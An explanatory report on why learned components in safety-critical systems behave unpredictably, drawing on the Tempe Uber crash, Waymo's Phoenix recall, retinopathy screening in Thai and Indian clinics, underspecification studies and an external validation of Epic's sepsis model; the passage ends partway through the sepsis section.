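# Why AI components in safety-critical systems used by people behave unpredictably

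## What makes an AI component unpredictable, and to whom

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as aircraft controls, railway signalling, radiation therapy machines or car brakes. For decades, engineers built the software in these systems from explicit rules. Many newer systems also contain AI components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. An AI component can surprise the engineers who built it, the testers who approved it and the people who depend on it. The last group matters most in human-facing systems, which people use, supervise or rely on during operation.

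A driverless taxi is one such system. Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In a typical driverless car, learned components detect vehicles, pedestrians and signs in sensor data and predict where the vehicles and pedestrians will go. A medical chatbot is another such system. ChatGPT has had a health section for US users since July 2026, and they can connect their medical records to it (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to an OpenAI figure cited in a Chinese news report (IT之家, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

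According to the textbook chapter *Safety*, software can do harm by controlling a machine directly or by presenting results that people act on. Someone who reads that chest pain can wait until morning, and waits, may die. This is a reason to class chatbots with cars as safety-critical, though the classification is debatable because chatbots don't move anything. The most thorough recent engineering study, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), concentrates on physical systems and leaves out chatbots, though its committee acknowledges that they too can cause harm. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, covers both but warns that safety is less well defined for chatbots and treatment advice than for robots.

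### Hazards, requirements and faults

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a stopped truck without braking, or a heart attack patient having been advised to stay at home. A requirement is a statement of what the system must do, which people can use to judge its behaviour. The operating conditions are the places, weather, users and tasks for which engineers design the system, called the "operational design domain" for road vehicles. For a car, they might be freeways in daylight and good weather. They are much looser for a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives the audience as US users aged 18 and over, but those users may bring any illness and describe it in any words.

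Failures come in two kinds that call for different remedies. In a random hardware failure, a part such as a car's sensor wears out. The manufacturer can estimate how often this happens, but nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail. A spare sensor helps, because if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in a million. A systematic failure comes from a design fault that is present in every copy. A second copy of the same software doesn't help, because it fails on the same input as the first.

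On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle, across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept driving, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the persistent mismatch in orientation between the tow truck and the pickup led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Neither car had passengers, and no one was injured. Because the whole fleet had the fault, Waymo updated the software on all its cars.

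### The classical method and what learning does to it

Classical safety engineering is a method for finding hazards, and the faults behind them, before anyone gets hurt. It does not guarantee zero risk. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and consider a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military use. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, devise safeguards, write them into requirements, build to those requirements, check the result, and keep monitoring it in service. Textbooks draw this sequence as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, implementation at the point, and checking up the right arm. Checking consists of verification, which establishes that the system matches its specification, and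 validation, which establishes that a system matching that specification is fit for its purpose.

The method has a good record. The fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years for a person who flies every day.

It relies heavily on the written specification, which is where learned components first cause trouble, because nobody can define in pixel values what makes a picture contain a car. A set of training examples takes the place of the specification, as the National Academies explain, and the set is always incomplete because no one can collect every camera image in combination with every laser scanner return. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two known inputs should get a response between the two known responses. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption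 poorly.

The method also assumes that engineers know the environment. A public road is what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of object appear even within the stated operating conditions. Engineers can add a detector to flag anything novel, but the detector is usually a learned component too. Training gives it only the features that the training task needed, so it can miss an object that is new in some other respect. A camera-based check for fog, meant to keep the car within its operating conditions, can fail for similar reasons. Engineers can test a novelty detector on novelties held back from training, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the ones it will encounter.

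The National Academies compare 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard picture-recognition benchmark, with a common expectation of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The comparison is a little unfair. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 model and counts errors per picture, whereas safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, and a car captures many images of the same object. But correcting for these differences would not come close to closing the gap, and the committee does not expect better learning alone to close it either. It proposes designing the rest of the system around a fallible part, for example by adding radar or having the car slow down when the vision software cannot identify something 100 metres ahead.

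In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe two more assumptions of traditional engineering that fail. One is that a responsible human operator can step in, but an emergency brake has to act faster than a person can. The other is that behaviour is deterministic, so that a test result still holds later. They also separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of the technique. A program of hand-written rules would have met the same backwards pickup and quite possibly had no rule for it, so some of the unpredictability people blame on machine learning comes from driving on open roads.

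### Four senses of "unpredictable"

When people call an AI component unpredictable they may have any of four things in mind.

An AI component may give different outputs for the same input. Chatbots commonly choose each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two people who type identical symptoms can receive different advice. Conventional software can also vary in this way. Rueß and Burton mention a NASA study of a car's acceleration software, whose parallel processes could interfere with one another's sensor readings. The investigators judged the software untestable.

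A slight change in input may sharply change an AI component's output. Rueß and Burton define the opposite property. A network N is locally ε-resilient at an input x if N(x′) equals N(x), or is similar to it, for every x′ whose distance from x is less than ε. In a well-known failure of resilience, an image classifier labels a photograph of a school bus correctly, but labels it "ostrich" after a researcher alters the pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. A sharp change is a defect only if the difference in input should not have mattered, and a requirement is needed to decide that. For example, if a patient adds the words "and my left arm is numb", the advice should change abruptly.

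The component may fail in a situation that nobody foresaw and the engineers had not prepared for, as with the pickup in Phoenix. This can happen without any randomness or sensitivity to small changes in input.

Finally, behaviour that the designer expected may still surprise the user. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) used a deliberately crude program that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative by adding up a score for each word. They knew its weaknesses and chose examples that showed them. For instance, it mishandles negation and classified "Wasn't good..." as positive. A user seeing that result for the first time would find it bizarre. Similarly, a driver-assistance system that switches itself off in fog, as specified, can surprise a driver who never learned that fog was outside its operating conditions.

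### Predictable to whom, and about what

A component can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, one that works 70 percent of the time and fails at random otherwise is very hard to predict one run at a time but very easy to predict over many runs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses the equivalent case of a biased coin. The best forecast for any single run is a 0.7 probability of success. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which nobody can reduce without more information. Yet over 10,000 independent runs, the number of successes will fall within about 90 of 7,000 about 95 percent of the time.

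Waymo reports that over about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had. That implies about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. An insurer could use these figures to estimate how many crashes to expect, provided the software and streets stay much the same, but not to predict which trips will end in one. A fleet's failures also aren't independent, because cars that share a fault will fail wherever the situation that triggers it occurs. In Phoenix, this happened twice within minutes.

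AI systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's depend on fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can tell in advance when to stay at home. For two more cars, the passenger needs to know both, and for the remaining two, neither fact helps much. A careful operator could therefore use some of the cars safely but not others.

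Now take a fully deterministic network, which gives the same output every time for the same input. In principle it is perfectly predictable: run it on the input and look. But a grey-scale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions, and testers will look at a vanishing fraction of them. A wrong output can sit in the network from the day of release, fixed and repeatable, until a car meets the picture that triggers it. Determinism removes variation between runs. It does nothing about places where nobody looked. (A component that always fails is perfectly predictable too, so predictability had better not stand in for safety.)

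*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* puts the common thread into a formula. In its simpler form, the unpredictability of a system is

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s the system and u the user; V is the outcome someone wants to forecast, such as safe arrival, and v is what actually happens. The forecast is p̂, and S is a penalty that grows as the forecast gets worse. F is the set of forecasting methods open to the observer, given limits on data, time and computing power. Changing F changes the answer even if the car stays the same. Predictability therefore depends on the observer, the question and the available evidence, and once those three are fixed, Q is a definite number. Because predictability depends on the observer, lawyers need a standard one. On the paper's account, liability depends on whether any diligent method could have foreseen the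 harm, regardless of what the designers foresaw.

Users may misjudge how well they can predict a system. Schuff and colleagues showed participants 20 verdicts of the review-sorting program and then asked them to predict its verdicts on new sentences. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, participants' predictions got worse, but they did not rate the program as less predictable. With 25 people at each noise level, the study could have missed a modest drop in the ratings, and sorting restaurant reviews is not a safety-critical task. Still, the result shows that people's perceived ability to predict a system needs to be measured separately from their actual ability.

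### Three questions for sorting a failure

Since "unpredictable" covers so much, it is more useful to ask of a particular failure:

1. Would a better requirement have prevented it?
2. Would more testing have revealed it?
3. Does it occur only with a person involved?

The question about requirements belongs to the left arm of the V and the question about testing to the right. The question about people doesn't fit well anywhere in the V. The National Academies concede that neither the V nor its more iterative successors capture the human role well. A "person" here is anyone who uses, supervises or relies on the system, such as a patient who leaves out a symptom or a safety driver who has stopped checking closely (automation complacency). Users can also be unpredictable to designers, and *Science of Safe AI* advises designers to assume that they will be.

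In hindsight, it is too easy to answer yes to the questions about requirements and testing, because after any accident an engineer can write a requirement that rules it out and a tester can stage the exact scene. A yes should count only if people could have written the requirement or run the test beforehand, with the knowledge and effort available to them. For testing, that also depends on how much evidence a safety claim needs. For the Phoenix collisions, both answers are probably yes. Towed vehicles are ordinary traffic, even if that one sat at an odd angle, and engineers could have written a requirement to predict a towed vehicle's path from the vehicle pulling it. Nine days later, Waymo was sending a tested fix to its fleet, which suggests that the scene was not hard to test once somebody had thought of it. The answer to the question about people is no, since both cars were empty and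 the tow truck's driver was not relying on them.

A single failure can involve a missing requirement, inadequate testing and the user's behavior. Suppose a man having a heart attack tells a chatbot that he has heartburn and feels tired, but doesn't mention his chest pain. The chatbot suggests an antacid, and he goes to bed. A requirement to ask about chest pain before giving any advice on heartburn would have caught the problem. A trial with real patients would also have caught it, but a test using complete, well-written case descriptions would not. The failure also depended on the patient leaving out his chest pain.

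## Design assumptions and incomplete requirements

Engineers tend to use a learned component for tasks whose requirements they can't write in full, such as recognising a car in a picture. They don't need training data to hold a car at 45 mph, because a formula can do that.

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes how vision algorithms are usually combined with conventional rules. The algorithm processes tens of thousands of similar images until it can attach a label, such as "tiger", to a certain pattern of lines. The rules then use the label to decide what the car does, such as stopping if there is a tiger in its path. The engineers who write the rules have to work with whatever labels the classifier produces, and the engineers who train the classifier may not know which labels the rules treat differently.

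Engineers set some of an AI component's requirements without writing them down as requirements. They decide which situations the component is meant to handle when they choose which examples to collect, and they decide the right answer in each when they label those examples. They also choose a scoring rule, which determines how heavily training penalises a missed pedestrian compared with a false alarm. Because these choices don't look like requirements, a safety reviewer who examines every sentence of the specification may never open the labelling guide.

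### How a gap travels

Suppose a company starts from the requirement "the car must stop for pedestrians", which doesn't specify whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. The company hires people to label objects in photographs as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. For a woman pushing a bicycle, 60 percent choose "pedestrian" and 40 percent choose "cyclist".

A common scoring rule penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the label that the human chose. If q is the probability that the model gives to "pedestrian" for pictures like this one, the average penalty is

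−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.6. So the best-scoring model is one that splits people with bicycles 60–40, and a small change in the view from one moment to the next can tip the leading label either way. By its own score, the training has gone perfectly. A test is unlikely to raise the alarm either. If five of 1,000 pedestrians in the test set are pushing bicycles, a model that gets all five wrong still scores 99.5 percent.

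A programmer writes a rule that a cyclist in a traffic lane will ride along the lane, which is true of nearly all cyclists. A woman then pushes her bicycle across the road, and the classifier, whose training labels were inconsistent because of one vague word in the requirement, outputs "cyclist". The rule predicts that she will stay in her lane, so the car doesn't slow down.

A sentence in the labelling guide defining anyone on foot as a pedestrian, whatever they are pushing, would help here. More photographs would not, because if the labels still split 60–40, they would only measure that split more precisely. Even consistent labels can fit many models that behave differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Cummings doubts more generally that companies can fill every gap with examples. She wrote in 2021 that when a branch hides part of a road sign, many engineers will ask for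 more pictures of hidden signs, and that the work starts again with each new sensor and each new set of conditions. Waymo's expansion since then suggests that a company can get further than she expected, but not that anyone has a complete list of the gaps.

### The Tempe crash

Something similar to the invented case happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

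The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., the road was dry and the streetlights were on. The 49-year-old woman was crossing about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

Uber's software detected objects with laser scanning (lidar), radar and cameras, and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and the usual goal for its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and predicted that they would stay where they were. It also assigned no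 goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed and direction that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman in Tempe as one.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Travelling at 44 mph |
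| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
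| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering around is no longer possible; one-second delay starts |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Delay ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

For the first four seconds, whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. She was walking across the road, towards the car's lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so neither called for braking.

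At 1.2 seconds, the software registered an emergency, which Uber had defined as needing a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe. By then it could not prevent this collision within those limits, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.

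The car was travelling at 19.3 m/s when the emergency began and covered about 22 metres before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² all the way would have cut the impact speed to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s (18 mph instead of 39). But with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining, and the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay without also raising the jerk limit would therefore have achieved little.

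The Volvo also had its own factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes its results optimistic, but a British test centre restaged the crash with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

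The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the video from the camera that faced the operator. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

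### The learned part and the code around it

It takes some inference to tell which parts of this failure came from learned software and which from conventional software. Companies normally train an object classifier on data, whereas most of the other steps in the NTSB's account read like rules a programmer wrote. If so, the learned part detected and located the woman adequately but classified her badly. The system detected her at about 350 feet and kept locating her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her.

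Those label changes led to a collision because of the software's written rules. Each time her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It also treated "other" objects as stationary, assigned no crossing goal to people outside crosswalks and delayed braking. A much simpler program that ignored her label and extended the line through her last few positions would very probably have predicted that she was heading for the car's lane. The NTSB accepts that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system but says that Uber should have planned for mistakes. Uber's engineers had instead written path-prediction rules that worked only if the label was stable.

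In one passage, the NTSB attributes the misclassification itself to the absence of a crosswalk. If that is right, the assumption about where people cross also affected the classifier.

In this case, Uber clearly could have written a better requirement beforehand. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, but its software had no jaywalking goal.

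After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and arranged for Volvo's braking to stay on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because that version also classified her better, the simulation doesn't show which changes would have been enough.

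### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Designers also make assumptions about where people will use a system. Google had developed a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, and a patient could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. In principle, the program could give a result in under ten minutes with over 90 percent accuracy.

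Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that the deep learning program required better eye photographs than the clinics could always produce. An article in MIT Technology Review, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), gives the details. Google had trained the program on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject images below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, sometimes of eyes they believed were healthy. The program also ran on remote servers, and several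 clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic got through ten people in two hours.

The quality threshold was a numerical requirement that the program give no answer rather than an unreliable one. This is sensible for accuracy, but an accuracy figure for accepted images does not count the patients who get no answer, and nobody had set an effective requirement for how many of them there could be in an ordinary clinic. A rejection can also harm a patient who can't take another day off work and never has the second examination. Observation and interviews cannot establish how often that happened, but they did show that the program could help. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool.

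The Thai study describes an early deployment, and later results are considerably better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4 percent of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked the images, and produced about as few false alarms. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, report on Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, it detected 97.0 percent of the severe cases among gradable images. It graded the rest as moderate, which was still enough for a referral, so every severe case in the sample received one.

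Those figures deserve some caution because many of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and the sample included only images on which three specialists agreed. The system still judged 20.9 percent of the images ungradable, close to the share in the Thai clinics, while the specialists judged 13.1 percent ungradable. Much of the trouble therefore came from the photographs and the eyes themselves, and the rest came from the designers setting a stricter threshold than the specialists used. The system could not grade almost a third of patients over 60. The clinics referred these patients to a doctor, so the system did not pass them as healthy, but each referral has a cost. Brant and colleagues note that designers could adjust the threshold for each institution.

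The system's designers set the threshold for disease to miss very few cases, so only about half of the patients it graded as severe actually had severe disease. Where specialists are scarce, that may be too many false alarms, or it may be an acceptable trade-off. Somebody has to decide which, and the threshold in the software implements a decision even if nobody discussed it.

Good results with one camera and one kind of operator may not carry over to others. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) tested a different product, which its developers had built from photographs of dilated pupils. In a house-to-house survey across India, field workers with little training photographed undilated pupils with a handheld camera. The product correctly identified only 62.7 percent of the eyes that needed a referral.

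### Cummings on errors moved into design

In Tempe and in the Thai clinics, people had made important choices long before the systems were in use. Cummings makes this argument more generally in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, which she wrote for IEEE Spectrum after working as senior safety adviser at the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The regulator linked 94 percent of accidents to driver error, but it called that error the last event in a chain of causes and warned against treating it as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design may come earlier in the chain. Advocates of driverless cars often cite the statistic as showing that drivers cause 94 percent of accidents, and conclude that removing drivers will remove most of the danger.

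Cummings adds that people write software, and they make more mistakes as it grows more complex. Automation therefore shifts human error from drivers while driving to engineers while building the software. The engineers' errors are latent, so they stay hidden until a particular situation triggers them, which she thinks makes them far harder to deal with.

One of her examples is a driverless Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, a faulty model had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended. The lidar had measured the bus's position correctly, but the model rejected the measurement. As in Tempe, the design prevented the car from using correct information it already had.

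"Coding" is too narrow a word for the source of these errors, since labels, thresholds and the choice of training data can contain the same kind of error. Human error in the car also remained a factor in Tempe, where an operator was still supposed to be watching the road. The larger limitation is that the argument concerns where errors occur, not how many there are. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have. That could be true even if engineers' mistakes caused all of its remaining crashes, and replacing human drivers would still have been worthwhile.

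### Fixing a fault once for a whole fleet

Latent errors do not seem harder to deal with when engineers have found the fault, understood it and traced it to a rule. A company can correct a software fault once and send the correction to every car, as Waymo did after the Phoenix collisions, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss teaches nobody else. Uber's rule about discarding earlier positions was a fault that engineers could trace in this way. A programmer could change the rule, and other people could check the change.

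Until someone finds a fault in a shared system, every car in the fleet has it. Every XC90 in Uber's test fleet, including the 40 based in Tempe, ran the same system as the car that crashed.

A fault in a learned component is harder to correct without affecting the component's other behaviour. To make a network better at recognising people with bicycles, engineers retrain it on new examples, which changes internal numbers it also uses to recognise everything else. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. The company therefore has to retest ordinary cases as well as the scene that went wrong. Even a change to a written rule can have side effects. Uber had added its one-second delay to prevent false alarms, and reported no increase in them after removing it. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph at the time of the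 crash, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

A fix can also go out of date. Cummings gives the example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses, where its model may no longer detect buses reliably. Further incidents have occurred after at least one fleet-wide fix.

Some faults are only partly in the software. Google could have lowered its quality threshold for every Thai clinic overnight, though its answers would have been less reliable, but no update would have improved the clinics' lighting or internet connections. The best threshold probably also differs between clinics. A clinic with a specialist on site can tolerate more rejections than one whose patients have to travel to another clinic on another day.

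## Behaviour that the training data leave open

When engineers retrain a car's neural network to fix a fault, the new network may match the old one on every test they run and still behave differently on the road. This is because training data determine how a model responds to inputs like those in the data, but often leave its response to other inputs open.

Ordinary training and testing can only narrow the choice to models whose average error, on data like the training data, is close to the lowest achievable. If those models behave differently on other kinds of data, chance details of training determine which one the company gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies this problem, called underspecification, as a key reason why models that test well disappoint in practice.

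In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. For example, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied strongly on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they believe are cancerous. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

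Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen whether or not the model still performs well. A shortcut, by contrast, is a property of a particular model, and it may do no harm until a shift removes the feature the model relies on.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of moles, half of them cancerous. Every cancerous mole has an irregular border and an ink mark beside it, and no harmless mole has either. Let b be 1 if the border is irregular and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if there is an ink mark and 0 if not. The classifier computes a score

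w₁b + w₂m

and reports cancer if the score is above 0.5.

Model A has weights (1, 0) and uses only the border, while model B has weights (0, 1) and uses only the ink. Both classify all 1,000 photographs correctly and will get a perfect score on test photographs from the same clinic. The company then releases the classifier as a phone app. People at home don't draw on their moles, so model B classifies every cancer as harmless. It also gives a false alarm for any harmless mole that a doctor has marked for a later check. On 100 unmarked cancers with irregular borders and 100 marked harmless moles with regular borders, model A gets all 200 right and model B gets none.

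Whether the company gets model A or model B depends on the weights that training starts from. Training usually begins with random weights and changes each one in small steps that reduce the error. Here b equals m in every photograph, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If the penalty is the squared error, training settles when the weights add up to 1. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) therefore ends at (1, 0), which is model A, and a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at model B. More photographs of the same kind would not change either result, but one photograph of a harmless mole with an ink mark would, given enough training, lead both runs to model A, because only w₂ = 0 fits that photograph.

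Now suppose that the border matches the diagnosis in only 90 percent of the training photographs, while the ink always does. Relying on the ink now gives the better score, so every run will learn to do it. The model still uses a shortcut, but here the training data favour it over the correct feature. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by training several copies of the model. If all the copies have the same defect, the data probably favoured it. If the copies differ, the data did not determine which feature to use.

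The same problem occurs in models without neural networks, and D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. But the model predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infectious at the epidemic's peak in the first case, and under 5 percent in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

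### Copies that differ only in the random seed

To look for underspecification in real systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed. This number sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then gave the trained networks an ordinary test, followed by stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular requirement.

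Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

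Their medical imaging case involved diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the Thai clinics. They made ten copies of a classifier that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

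The copies' AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test. AUCs vary more on smaller samples anyway, but the researchers found that sample size was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also compared the risks that two of the copies predicted with how often patients had the disease. The two copies looked nearly identical on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one, so a clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to tell which copy it had.

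Ten copies and one new camera are a small basis for a general conclusion. The same experiment on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker results. Only one of the four skin types tested showed suggestive evidence of variation beyond sampling noise (p = 0.03), which could easily happen by chance in four tests.

They found that a language model's reliance on a shortcut could also depend on the seed. They made 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, which rated how similar two sentences were. The versions' ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But some versions used gender stereotypes as a shortcut and rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a version's gender preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.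 Those with the strongest stereotypes were barely more accurate than the others.

More recent evidence on language models is more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that the runs generally developed in very similar ways, apart from a few outliers. The largest model had 410 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards, and the study did not concern safety-critical uses. Training a leading model 50 times for such a comparison would be extremely expensive.

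D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method that produced it. This is another reason to retest a network after retraining it.

Disagreement between copies can also serve as a warning. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on the labels for 24.5 percent of ordinary pictures of 113 kinds of object, but for 50.9 percent of pictures of the same kinds of object in more varied settings and positions. A car could run several copies and slow down when they disagree. This fails when every copy has learned the same shortcut, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

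### A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model trained on past patient records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals across the US adopted the model before outside researchers had published much about its accuracy.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

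Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 percent), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent of the total). Only about 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, and doctors had recognised many of those cases without the model's help. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find one such patient.

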